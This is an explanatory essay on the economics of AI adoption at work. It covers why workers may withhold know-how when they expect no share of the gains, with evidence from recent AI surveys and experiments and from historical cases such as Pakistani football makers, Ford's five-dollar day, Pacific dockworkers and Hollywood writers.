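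Firms can also give a small team an AI system and let the team work out how to use it, as Microsoft did with its 11 developers. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, worked on real product ideas. People working alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those of two-person teams without it. A firm could respond by halving its teams or pursuing twice as many ideas. But the experiment lasted only a day, so it doesn't show whether small teams can keep up this quality for months or whether the rest of the company can copy them.

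A company can instead redesign a whole process from the centre, as several have done with customer support. Older evidence suggests that this works best when work practices change together. Casey Ichniowski, Kathryn Shaw and Giovanna Prennushi (1997) compared 36 steel-finishing lines at 17 companies. Lines that combined teamwork, training, flexible jobs, incentive pay and job security were substantially more productive than traditional lines. Introducing any of these practices alone had little or no effect.

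Finally, firms can cut staff, either once AI is doing the work or in the hope that it will. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan reported in the Harvard Business Review in January 2026 on a survey of 1,006 executives worldwide. Sixty per cent said their organisation had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, but only 2 per cent said it had made large cuts because of AI it was actually using. The 60 per cent figure may not be typical of firms in general, since most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had had no effect on employment.

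### Block, Salesforce and Klarna

On 26 February 2026 Jack Dorsey, chief executive of Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He said the business was strong and that AI tools allowed smaller teams to do more. Block expected the cuts to cost between $450 million and $500 million, or more than $100,000 for each person who left. Its shares rose by more than 15 per cent the next day, so shareholders gained before anyone could know whether the smaller company would work. AI may be only part of the reason for the cuts. Block had employed fewer than 4,000 people at the end of 2019, and Dorsey acknowledged that it had hired too many during the pandemic.

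Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, cut support jobs after its AI started doing the work. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that AI agents were handling about half of customer conversations and that the support staff had shrunk from 9,000 to about 5,000. The company said it had moved hundreds of support workers into other jobs, such as sales, which would account for only a small part of the reduction. Salesforce sells the same AI agents to its customers, so Benioff had a reason to make the results sound impressive. In December 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce was relying more on fixed rules in its agents because language models sometimes skipped instructions.

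In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its AI assistant was handling two thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 agents. It had also stopped hiring and let its workforce shrink as people left. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna partly reversed course and began recruiting people for customer service again, so that customers could always reach a person.

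Klarna kept using AI, though. By November 2025 it said its assistant did the work of 853 agents, and its staff had fallen from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907. Siemiatkowski had promised employees that some of the savings would go into their pay, and average pay per employee, including benefits, rose from $126,000 to $203,000. The wage bill (average pay times headcount) fell from about $700 million to $590 million while revenue roughly doubled. The people who stayed got a large return on their labour, partly because there were about half as many of them. Average pay may also have risen partly because lower-paid staff were more likely to leave.

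### Do firms that share the gains adopt more?

The evidence does not show whether firms that share gains or promise jobs adopt more AI. Yotzov and colleagues find that firms that pay more are more likely to use it, which fits Nadella's argument. But those firms are also larger and more productive, and high wages give a firm more reason to automate. In Denmark, workers used chatbots much more when their employers encouraged it, but their pay was not noticeably higher. Klarna shared its gains and went further with AI than most, but it also employed far fewer people, and it is one company. The steel lines show that incentive pay and job security can raise productivity as part of a larger set of changes, but that evidence does not concern AI or measure adoption.

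A good test would compare similar firms that buy the same AI at the same time, where only some guaranteed workers their jobs or a share of the savings before buying it. Researchers could then measure how far each group had changed its work a year or two later.

Ordinary obstacles explain much of the slow pace of adoption. Businesses that did not use AI most often said that it did not apply to what they did (Bonney, Breaux and Buffington, 2024). AI has improved much since then, but a plumber or a small café may still have little use for it.

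Errors matter more for a whole process than for a single task. If AI gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, a process with ten steps comes out right only about 60 per cent of the time. An accountant who uses AI for one step can catch its mistakes, but a firm that automates all ten needs another way to find them, and someone has to be liable for those it misses. Data and cost also slow automation, since AI cannot use a client file that exists only on paper, and firms have to pay for computing before they see any savings.

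Use of ChatGPT Enterprise accelerated in early 2026 among firms that had bought it at quite different times, which Chatterji and colleagues take as a sign that something affected all customers. This also suggests that better AI was the cause, because a sudden improvement in how firms share their gains would not fit the pattern. The share of American firms using AI also rose by about two fifths between November 2025 and October 2026, while labour's share of income fell to a record low. Unshared gains may have held adoption back somewhat, but evidently not enough to stop it accelerating.

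Errors, liability and cost explain less well why people with the same job and similar tasks differ so much in whether they use AI. Some of the difference is surely habit. As McElheran told MIT Sloan, very few people start Monday morning with a blank slate. The rest could come from skill, managers, or what staff expect to happen to them if the tools work.

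## Do workers hold back when they expect no share?

Staff who expect to lose out if a new tool works can slow its adoption more easily in an office than on a production line. In a factory, an engineer can watch a job, time it and design a machine to do it, and a foreman can count the parts at the end of the shift. An insurance manager can count the claims each person settles, but may not find out that someone settled them badly until a lawsuit two years later.

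Much of the skill in such a job is tacit knowledge, know-how that people use but have not written down. An experienced claims handler may sense that a story is false before she can say why. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Cullen and co-authors that documents gaps between what workers know and what their organisations have captured.

AI makes a worker's know-how more valuable to an employer, because a system that has absorbed it can use it when the worker is not there. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer tools for building "agent skills", which are packages of instructions, examples and scripts that tell an AI agent how to do a recurring task. Somebody has to supply the examples and correct the agent's mistakes. A claims handler who corrects an AI draft and records why makes the next draft better, but one who rewrites it without explanation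 does not. The customer gets the same letter either way, so a manager can hardly tell which the handler did.

### A worker who halves the time a task takes

Suppose the claims handler earns $60 an hour and writes 40 reports a week, each taking an hour. She works out how to make an AI system do most of the job, so a report now takes her half an hour, and nobody else knows.

She can keep quiet, hand in 40 reports as usual and have 20 hours a week to herself. She still has to sit at her desk, so suppose each of those hours is worth only $15 to her. If she tells her manager, the firm gains 20 hours of work worth $1,200 a week, and what she gets depends on how the firm responds.

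| What happens | Worth to her each week | Worth to the firm each week |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps the method secret | $300 of free time | nothing |
| She reveals it and the firm doubles her target | nothing | $1,200 |
| She reveals it and the firm pays her 30% of the gain | $360 | $840 |

Sharing leaves both sides better off than secrecy as long as she gets more than a quarter of the gain (300 ÷ 1,200). The 30 per cent in the table is roughly the share of a patent's profits that US workers received.

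The offer looks worse if she thinks the method might cost her the job, since the firm now needs half as many hours to write the same reports. If there is a one in ten chance that the firm dismisses her, and dismissal would cost her half a year's pay, or $62,400, the risk costs her $6,240 on average. Sharing brings her only $60 a week more than secrecy, so it would take two years to make up for that. She also cannot get her free time back if the firm stops paying the bonus. Even with no risk to her job, the firm would have to pay it for at least five sixths as long as she could have kept the secret for sharing to leave her no worse off.

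Economists call it the ratchet effect when workers hold back effort or ideas because a good result today brings a higher target or fewer jobs tomorrow. The sociologist Donald Roy observed this while working as a drill operator in a machine shop near Chicago in 1944 and 1945. The shop paid by the piece. On jobs with generous rates, the men stopped at about $1.25 an hour, although they could have earned more, because they expected the company to re-time the job and cut the rate if anyone exceeded that amount. On jobs with poor rates, they worked slowly and collected the guaranteed hourly minimum.

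Robert Gibbons turned the argument into a model in 1987. In his model, the worker knows how hard the job is and the firm does not. If neither side can commit to what it will do later, no pay scheme stops the worker from restricting output, because the worker foresees that the firm would use anything it learned to pay less in the next period. Edward Lazear had argued a year earlier that well-chosen piece rates could solve the problem. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, trace the disagreement to Lazear's assumption that employers can commit to future rates.

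### Why a promise to share is hard to believe

Once the claims handler has explained her method, the firm can use it without her cooperation. A contract could in principle bind the firm to share the gain, but it would have to define that gain before she has described the method. Managers also move on, and a new owner may ignore the previous owner's promises.

Even an honest employer may be unable to pay. If competitors adopt the method and cut their prices, the $1,200 goes to customers and little is left to share. *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect* (Carmichael and Macleod, 2000) concludes that workers on piece rates will inevitably keep good ideas to themselves in a competitive environment. It finds that firms can win cooperation in some less competitive settings, citing nineteenth-century English cotton spinning and Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment. Lincoln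 Electric is also known for promising its established staff that it will not lay them off.

In a 1993 paper, the same two economists explained why protected jobs help. If a firm trains people for several kinds of work and moves them when one kind disappears, a worker who finds a labour-saving method does not put herself out of a job. In the example, such a guarantee would remove the $6,240 risk but would not replace the $300 of free time, so she would still want some of the gain. Few employers of knowledge workers offer one, and Nadella could not give one at Microsoft.

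In a laboratory experiment, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found that people playing workers held back a good deal when there was no competition in the labour market and hardly at all when there was. This seems to contradict Carmichael and Macleod on competition, but the workers in the experiment were hiding their own ability, which an underpaid worker can take to another firm. If she reveals a method, the first firm keeps it after she leaves.

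*Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016) reports that people paid by the piece held back when the experimenters judged them one by one. They showed little sign of it when the experimenters judged the whole group, since each person then gained by leaving the restraint to others. When group members could talk to one another, as Roy's workmates did all the time, they held back again.

### Footballs in Pakistan

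The cleanest experiment on sharing gains with workers and adopting new technology took place in Sialkot, Pakistan, where about 135 firms made some 30 million footballs a year. A standard ball has 20 hexagonal panels and 12 pentagonal ones, which a cutter stamps out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Hexagons fit together with little waste but pentagons do not, and the usual die produced about 250 pentagons from a sheet. Atkin and colleagues designed one that produced more than 270. The new die would cut a typical firm's total costs by nearly 1 per cent, and the firm could recover the cost of switching in 43 days. Profit margins in the industry were about 8 per cent.

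In May 2012 the researchers gave the new die to 35 randomly chosen firms and showed a cutter at each how to use it. Fifteen months later only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it. The researchers asked 18 of the other firms why they were not using it, and ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling.

The cutters had good reason to hold back, because more than 90 per cent of firms paid purely by the piece and the new die was slower. In later tests, cutters took 2 minutes 52 seconds to cut a sheet with the new die, compared with about 2 minutes 15 seconds with the old one. Even allowing for the extra panels, a cutter would have earned roughly 14 per cent less an hour while cutting pentagons, and the owner would have kept the whole saving on leather. Compensating the cutters would have been cheap, because their wages made up only about half a per cent of the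 cost of a ball.

In September 2013 the researchers randomly split the 31 firms still in business into two groups. At 15 firms they offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could use the new die competently. They reminded the other 16 of its benefits and offered another demonstration. Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of those in the bonus group had adopted it, and none in the other group had. Across all 31 firms, the offer raised the probability of adoption by about 32 percentage points. The two bonuses cost $270 in total, and the median firm stood to save $413 a month.

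At one firm the cutter had told the owner that the die gave only two to four extra panels a sheet, but privately told the researchers that it gave ten to twelve. When the owner asked him to cut a sheet on the spot, he got 275 panels, and the firm adopted the die.

Atkin and colleagues use a model to explain why owners believed cutters who had a reason to mislead them. In the model, a new die can be useless, faster, or cheaper to run but slower. Cutter and owner agree about the first two types, so the cutter's opinion is usually worth having, and the owner follows it even for the third type, where it is wrong. A law firm partner who asks her associates about an AI tool is in much the same position. They will be frank about a tool that produces bad work and keen on one that gets them home earlier, but they are least reliable about one that saves the firm money at their expense.

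Amit Khandelwal, one of the researchers, concludes in Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics* that firms may have to give workers a share of the benefits to learn from them which technologies to adopt. The experiment supports this, but it was small, and the payment was not the only difference between the groups. The researchers also explained the conflict of interest to owners in the bonus group, though they argue that the explanation alone could not account for the result. The die made more work for cutters, so nobody risked losing a job over it. A month's pay could overcome the fear of a modest loss of earnings, though one cutter turned it down as not worth "all the tensions in future", and somebody who expects AI to take the whole job would want far more.

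### Why people conceal their use of AI

University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) surveyed 47 countries and found that 57 per cent of employees who used AI admitted concealing it, either by not mentioning it or by presenting its output as their own. That figure includes people who did so only rarely, and it does not show why they did it. Most of the 27 per cent of employees who never used AI gave as their reason that the tools were not helpful or not required for their work, and fear for their jobs was not among the top answers.

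Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* gives a more encouraging figure, with roughly three in four US knowledge workers saying they are open about AI with their managers and colleagues. The survey is weak evidence because Atlassian sells software to office teams, chose the questions and gains from a striking result. The two findings are compatible, since a person can be open in general and still have hidden their AI use once.

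Workers may have good reason to hide their use of AI. In an Atlassian experiment with nearly 1,000 workers, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. Researchers at Duke University likewise found that people think AI users are less competent and less motivated, according to *AI Adoption Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers* (Shein, 2025).

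Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether this matters when money is at stake. He hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to sort images into categories. Each person gave an answer, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then switch. A personnel specialist would score the workers, and the best could return for twice the pay. Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

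Workers switched in 30.5 per cent of cases when nobody could see it and in 26.2 per cent when the specialist could, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. They all knew that the specialist had been told to judge their expected accuracy on the same task with the same AI, so they had good reason to take good advice. Telling them that the specialist already knew about their strong records made no difference. They most feared seeming to lack confidence in their own judgment.

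The workers' fear of being judged for using AI was reasonable. When Almog later had workers rate one another, with the raters' earnings depending on the other person's accuracy, they marked people down slightly more for three extra uses of the AI's advice than for one wrong answer. Sharing the gains would not stop workers from holding back for this reason, because those who held back already stood to gain from being accurate.

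Other people who don't mention using AI don't think they are hiding anything. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) draws on interviews that Anthropic's Claude conducted with workers about what they tell managers and clients. Many saw AI as just a way to work efficiently if it changed only the preparation and the client got the same product. They were more cautious when people expected to hear the worker's own voice.

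*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of Korean workers, comes closer to the case of the claims handler. It finds almost no correlation between the time workers save with AI and increases in their output, and concludes that they spend the saved time on leisure at work. Workers hiding the time they saved to avoid a higher target would do this, but so would workers whose managers had given them nothing else to do. Danish chatbot users, by contrast, mostly spent the time they saved on other work.

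### Refusal and fear of job losses

Surveys that report sabotage of AI mostly come from vendors too. Writer, which sells AI software to companies, reported in 2025 that 31 per cent of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, for example by refusing to use the tools. Refusing to use a bad tool is hardly sabotage, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people set out to make AI fail.

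Managers can delay a whole team's adoption of a tool. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain one of three two-minute videos, chosen at random. One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another summarised evidence that it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies. Managers who saw the displacement video were 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations less inclined to adopt AI or argue for it than those who saw the neutral video, and about two thirds of them fell below the neutral group's average. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers already believed its message.

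The experiment is good evidence that the prospect of job losses puts managers off AI. But it measured their intentions only a few minutes after a video, and their bosses may overrule them. The managers who saw the displacement video also planned to hire slightly fewer people, so their reluctance about AI did not lead them to plan more jobs. None of the videos mentioned job guarantees or bonuses, so the experiment did not test whether a promise to share the gains would have reversed the effect.

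People do not always work less when they are paid less. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 people carry out production tasks in the video game Minecraft under a human manager, an AI manager or both. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut pay by 40 per cent, but workers' motivation did not fall. They also reacted less emotionally to its judgments than to a person's. The game was short and nobody had a secret method to protect, so the experiment is better evidence about effort than about sharing know-how.

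### Who owns what workers teach the system

An employer can try to get around workers' reluctance by recording their work. Song and colleagues mention a backlash among Meta's staff against the company's plan to collect data on their activity, including keystrokes and clicks, to train AI.

They also tested how people respond when an employer asks them to share their expertise. They gave 61 professionals in personnel, marketing, sales and management a realistic case, such as a confidential complaint about a manager. An AI system then turned each person's decisions, written reasoning and conversations into a reusable skill, and participants decided whether the company could keep it for use either by human colleagues or by AI systems. Participants were less willing to authorise use by AI. Those asked to share with colleagues tended to write about helping others, while those asked to share with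 AI worried about losing control and being replaced. Participants expected credit and continued control to make them more willing, though some preferred to stay anonymous. The sample was small, and because the company was imaginary, participants faced no consequences for refusing.

The law mostly favours the employer. In the United States and Britain, an employer normally owns what employees write as part of their job, but employees can take their general skill with them when they leave. Recording their work turns know-how into something the employer owns. The claims handler keeps her judgment when she changes jobs, but her old employer keeps the agent skill built from her corrections. German law entitles employees to payment for patentable inventions that their employer claims, but this does not cover corrections to an AI draft.

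In *Satya Nadella's Insights on the Future of Organic Intelligence (OI)*, Feldstein (2026), who works on education technology, responds to Nadella's essay on human capital and token capital. His main objection is that nothing in Nadella's design ensures the increase in employees' value that Nadella promises. He argues that workers are valuable only as long as they keep producing new ideas, and that the firm can hand each idea to cheaper people guided by the AI. He calls the arrangement "extractive".

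His remedy is for the system to record who contributed what, in a standard digital record of skills that workers own and can show to other employers. Feldstein's employer, 1EdTech, maintains the core technical standards for such records, so it stands to gain. The idea does address a real weakness, because the method stays with the firm but a record that she invented it is evidence of her ability, which is what the workers in Charness and colleagues' experiment could take elsewhere. The record would help her less if AI vendors soon sold the same method to everybody, or if she didn't want to move. The firm would also have to cooperate, even though the records would make its best people easier for other employers to hire.

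### Firms that do without their staff's cooperation

A firm does not have to win over its staff if it can replace them. Newcomers have no old methods to protect, but they also lack the tacit knowledge that the firm wants. Firms that bought GitHub Copilot hired fewer beginners, rather than hiring more to avoid relying on reluctant veterans.

Firms can more easily buy know-how that is common to a whole profession. Companies such as Mercor pay lawyers, doctors and bankers by the hour to write examples and grade answers for AI developers. A lawyer who keeps her methods to herself cannot stop another from selling very similar ones, so holding back protects her only if nearly everybody in the profession does it. Outsiders cannot supply knowledge of one firm, however, and firms still need their workers' cooperation to use a good tool from outside. The Sialkot die came from outside and was free,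 but the cutters still kept it out of most firms.

Replacing only some of the staff can also weaken the remaining workers' reasons to make an effort. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) models a team whose members work in sequence and get some indication of whether the person before them made an effort. A worker has a reason to make an effort if she knows that her slacking may lead the next person to slack. An AI system in the next position does its task whatever she does, which weakens that reason. The firm may therefore do best to leave some of its AI capacity unused.

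Finally, a new competitor can build its whole process around AI without persuading anybody. This works, but it can take a long time. Sialkot's firms sold almost everything in competitive export markets, yet most ignored a die that would have paid for itself within weeks. One of the largest firms, which paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus, bought 40 dies. Atkin and colleagues also cite a 1961 study by Edwin Mansfield, who found that it took more than ten years for half of the major American iron and steel firms to adopt technologies that all of them eventually used. Competition should act faster in software, where a start-up can win customers in months, than in auditing or hospital care, where it needs licences and a reputation.

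Resistance is therefore more likely to delay AI than to prevent it, and the delay should be longest where the know-how is specific to one firm and new competitors struggle to enter. The claims handler will not be able to keep her secret forever. Once other insurers and software vendors know that a report takes half an hour, her manager will know too, and she will get the higher target without the $360.

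## Have workers made employers pay for automation before?

Britain mechanised for two generations while wages lagged far behind output. In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840 and real wages by only 12 per cent. He named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845. Wages then grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90 per cent.

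If Allen is right, the episode is the strongest historical evidence against the forecast that automation stalls when workers get no share. He argues that if wages had kept pace with output from the start, there would have been too little saving to buy the machines, because in his model only the owners of property save. Instead, the profit rate rose from about 10 per cent a year to more than 20, and owners invested the extra income in mills, steam engines and railways. By the middle of the century they had built up enough capital for the new methods, and wages began to rise with output. The argument about saving applies less well today, because firms can borrow from savers all over the world.

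The pause also depended on a fast-growing population. When Allen reran his model without the population growth, wages hardly lagged behind output.

### The dispute over British wages

Nicholas Crafts, whose estimates of output Allen had used, found a narrower gap. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), Crafts recalculates the growth of output per worker and points out that the wage series in Allen's model rose by more than the 12 per cent Allen quoted. Other historians have produced much higher wage figures. In *Unreal wages?* (2018), Humphries and Weisdorf looked at people hired by the year, because nobody knows how many days a year a day labourer worked.

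| Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Growth |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen's headline figure | 46% |
| Output per worker, corrected by Crafts | 39% |
| Real wages, Allen's headline figure | 12% |
| Real wages, the series in Allen's model | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two highest wage series, and Allen replies to Clark that wage growth pauses even with Clark's price index. The fairest comparison is probably that output grew 39 per cent and wages 18 per cent, about half as fast.

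Crafts' more important objection concerns labour's share of income. Workers' living standards depended on wages relative to the price of bread and rent, but the cost of labour to a mill owner depended on wages relative to the price of cloth, which was falling quickly. Measured against the prices of what Britain produced, wages kept up with output. On this basis labour's share rose from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44.4 per cent. Profits' share still rose, but at the expense of landowners' rents. If Crafts is right, the return on labour lagged without any fall in labour's share, so the period provides little evidence of what happens when owners take everything.

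Hand-loom weavers plainly lost, whatever happened to workers on average. According to the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), many survived on collapsing wages and 18-hour days while power looms took over their trade. Accepting less pay prolonged hand weaving but did not save it, much as the price channel would imply.

In *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, O'Connor doubts that we can learn about AI from any of these series, because Britain then had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state. Workers could do little to slow the adoption of machines except break them.

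### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers in southern England made employers pay for automation in 1830, when they rioted against threshing machines. Threshing, which separates grain from husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much as by hand. Between 1830 and 1832, rioters burned barns, attacked officials and smashed machines in more than 3,000 incidents, many in the name of an imaginary leader, "Captain Swing".

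*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. The researchers searched newspaper advertisements and farming surveys for machines in 9,674 parishes, and found at least one in about 5 per cent of them. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a machine and 13.6 per cent of those without. Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so the researchers also compared parishes by soil type. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots, though they had been no more riotous before 1830.

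By this method, each recorded machine led to more than six extra riots, which seems far too many when the average parish had 0.3. The estimate is probably so high because most machines are missing from the records. Only about one in nine parishes where rioters attacked a machine had one in the advertisements. If each recorded machine stands for nine real ones, each real machine led to about 0.7 extra riots, which is still a large effect.

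The link between machines and riots was a third as strong near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work. Elsewhere the government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé count 19 executions and nearly 500 people transported to Australia.

The riots may nevertheless have slowed the spread of the machines. Caprettini and Voth's working paper *Rage Against the Machines* (2017) reported that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. The published article omits this result, so the result deserves less weight than the other findings. Even if it holds, the labourers delayed the machines but got no share of the savings.

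### Ford's five-dollar day

Henry Ford's workers had no union, but they could quit individually. Ford's new assembly lines made the work quick to learn but miserable. In 1913 more than 50,000 people left a workforce that averaged 13,623, a turnover of 370 per cent. On an ordinary day one worker in ten was absent, and each absence could hold up everyone further along the line.

In January 1914 Ford cut the working day from nine hours to eight and raised minimum pay from about $2.34 to $5. The company expected this to cost $10 million, half of its forecast profit for the year, but profit rose from $27.1 million in 1913 to $31.8 million in 1914 and $40.3 million in 1915. *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986) found that turnover dropped to 54 per cent in 1914 and 16 per cent in 1915, while absenteeism fell from 10 to 2.5 per cent. It estimates that output per worker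 rose by 40 to 70 per cent, though some of that must have come from the assembly line.

If replacing a worker cost $30, lower turnover saved only about 16 cents per worker per day, around 6 per cent of the cost of the programme. Harder work explains more of the gain. A foreman recalled that managers wanted twice as much work for twice the wages, so "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines". Raff later concluded that Ford was sharing profits to head off collective action. *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* (Raff, 1988) argues that the usual theories of why high wages raise output fit the case badly.

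The number of jobs grew to an average of 18,028 in 1915 because Ford kept cutting the price of the Model T and sold far more of them. But the workers had no contract that protected their share. Ford called the extra money profit-sharing, committed to it for only a year and sent inspectors to workers' homes to check that they lived respectably. By 1919, inflation had reduced what $5 could buy to what about $2.70 had bought in 1914. Ford raised the minimum to $6 that year, which restored only part of the loss.

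### Dockworkers and typesetters who sold their work rules

Employers on the US Pacific coast had reason to pay dockworkers to give up their work rules and accept machinery. The dockworkers' union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), had won rules that capped most loads at 2,100 pounds, put eight men in a ship's hold where four could do the job, and required dockworkers to unpack and repack goods that arrived ready on pallets. Any port that mechanised against the union's wishes risked a strike that would leave ships idle.

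The union's leaders decided in 1957 to sell these rules because trucks and trains were taking cargo from the docks and they expected employers to bring in machines anyway. Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers could change methods and use labour-saving machines as long as they did not overwork anyone. In return they paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that they ran jointly with the union. The fund guaranteed pay to registered men whose hours fell because of machines, but not because of a slump in trade, and financed retirement benefits. If the union broke the agreement, the employers could withhold up to $13,650, the fund's whole daily value, for each day of a stoppage.

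The dockworkers got terms that the claims handler with a secret method could not. They knew what they would be paid before they gave anything up, a joint trust held the money, and an arbitrator settled disputes. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* puts the employers' savings between 1960 and 1966 at about $200 million, so the $27.5 million fund gave workers roughly a seventh of the gain, in addition to the wage increases of those years. By 1963 the union itself was demanding faster mechanisation, according to Air Freight News (2023), which makes this the clearest case in which giving workers a share sped up a technology.

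The container did the rest. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* reports that the dock work on a ship fell from 11,088 hours to about 850. The figures in Keesling (1979), *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, show how the gain was divided:

| Pacific coast docks | 1960 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo, million tons (bulk goods count for a fifth) | 19.9 | 56.5 |
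| Hours of dock work, millions | 23.8 | 12.0 |
| Labour cost per hour | $4.13 | $15.53 |
| Total labour cost | $98 million | $187 million |

US consumer prices roughly doubled over those years. In real terms, an hour of dock work therefore cost about 80 per cent more, but the total paid for labour fell slightly while cargo nearly tripled. The men who stayed gained a great deal, but the hours of work fell by half. The agreement protected only men already registered in 1960, and employers let numbers fall as those men retired.

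The 1966 renewal of the bargain increased retirement payments but dropped the wage guarantee. In 1971 and 1972 the union struck for 134 days and won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week. It also won a charge of $1 a ton on containers packed or unpacked near the ports, which was a private form of automation tax.

Strikes by New York's newspaper typesetters hurt publishers even faster, because a missed day's paper couldn't be sold later. The typesetters struck for 114 days in 1962 and 1963, partly over automation. By 1967 four of the city's seven main dailies had closed or merged, which gave both the remaining publishers and the union reason to settle. In 1974 the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* signed an 11-year contract with the union, led by Bertram Powers, that let them automate typesetting as they liked and guaranteed roughly 1,800 printers jobs for life. The *Times* set its last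 page in hot metal in July 1978. The printers kept their pay until they retired or took a buyout, and the trade disappeared as they left.

In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch's News International moved its London newspapers to a plant at Wapping that it had secretly equipped with computers. It dismissed about 5,500 striking workers, including printers, and kept publishing without them. The strike collapsed a year later.

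### Writers, actors and game testers

Hollywood writers are the best recent example of knowledge workers who bargained over AI. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike for 148 days. Under the deal that ended the strike, text from an AI system does not count as a writer's work or as source material (DLA Piper, 2023), so a studio cannot have a chatbot produce a draft and pay a writer the lower fee for rewriting it. Writers may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio cannot require them to (GameSpot, *Everything Hollywood Writers Got In Their New Contract*). The contract also set minimum numbers of writers for television series, the kind of staffing rule that the dockworkers had given up for payment.

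The writers protected the price of their work but got no payment out of the savings from AI. In 2026 they sought payment for the use of their scripts to train AI systems. The studios agreed to give written notice if they license scripts for training, and the guild can then ask to discuss payment, according to Screen Daily. But the studios would not fix any compensation in advance, TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* reports. The other AI terms from 2023 stay in place until May 2030. Most minimum fees rise by 1.5 per cent in the first year and 3 per cent in each of the next three, according to the WGA (2026) summary. That is about 11 per cent in all, which may barely match inflation.

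The guild's position had weakened for reasons that had little to do with AI. Studios had cut back on new series after the streaming boom, and the guild counted 42 per cent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the one before. Contract terms on AI do not help writers who cannot get hired. When WGA (2026) announced that 90 per cent of voters had approved the new contract, the guild's president called it a success "in the face of industry contraction".

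The actors' union also settled in 2026 without a strike, for four years instead of the usual three. The studios had asked for the longer term because they wanted stability, and SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026) says the union agreed only once they had offered enough in return, including stronger protection against synthetic performers. More than 90 per cent of votes were in favour, but only 19 per cent of members voted, according to Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026).

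Nadella's own company, Microsoft, has also signed an agreement on AI. In 2025 about 300 video game testers at its subsidiary ZeniMax ratified their first contract through the Communications Workers of America. Microsoft must tell the union in advance when its use of AI may affect their work, and bargain over it if asked. Unlike the dockworkers and typesetters, the testers did not get a guaranteed job or a fixed part of the savings.

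### Does worker power slow investment?

Economists have long worried that workers' bargaining power discourages investment, because of a problem called hold-up. Suppose a machine costs $100 and brings in $130. If workers can wait until the firm has bought it and then demand half of the $130, the owner is left with $65 and will not buy it. If both sides agree beforehand to split the $30 net gain, the owner ends up with $115 and buys it. The outcome depends on when the two sides bargain and whether they count the cost of the machine.

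Before August 1994, German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. A reform that month abolished the requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared firms founded just before and just after the change. Firms with workers on the board invested more and had more capital per employee. They did not pay higher wages, and a larger share of their income went to capital.

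So giving workers board seats did not deter investors, but it did not win workers a larger share either. Workers held a minority of the seats and could be outvoted. They may have used their influence to keep work in-house, since these firms also outsourced less.

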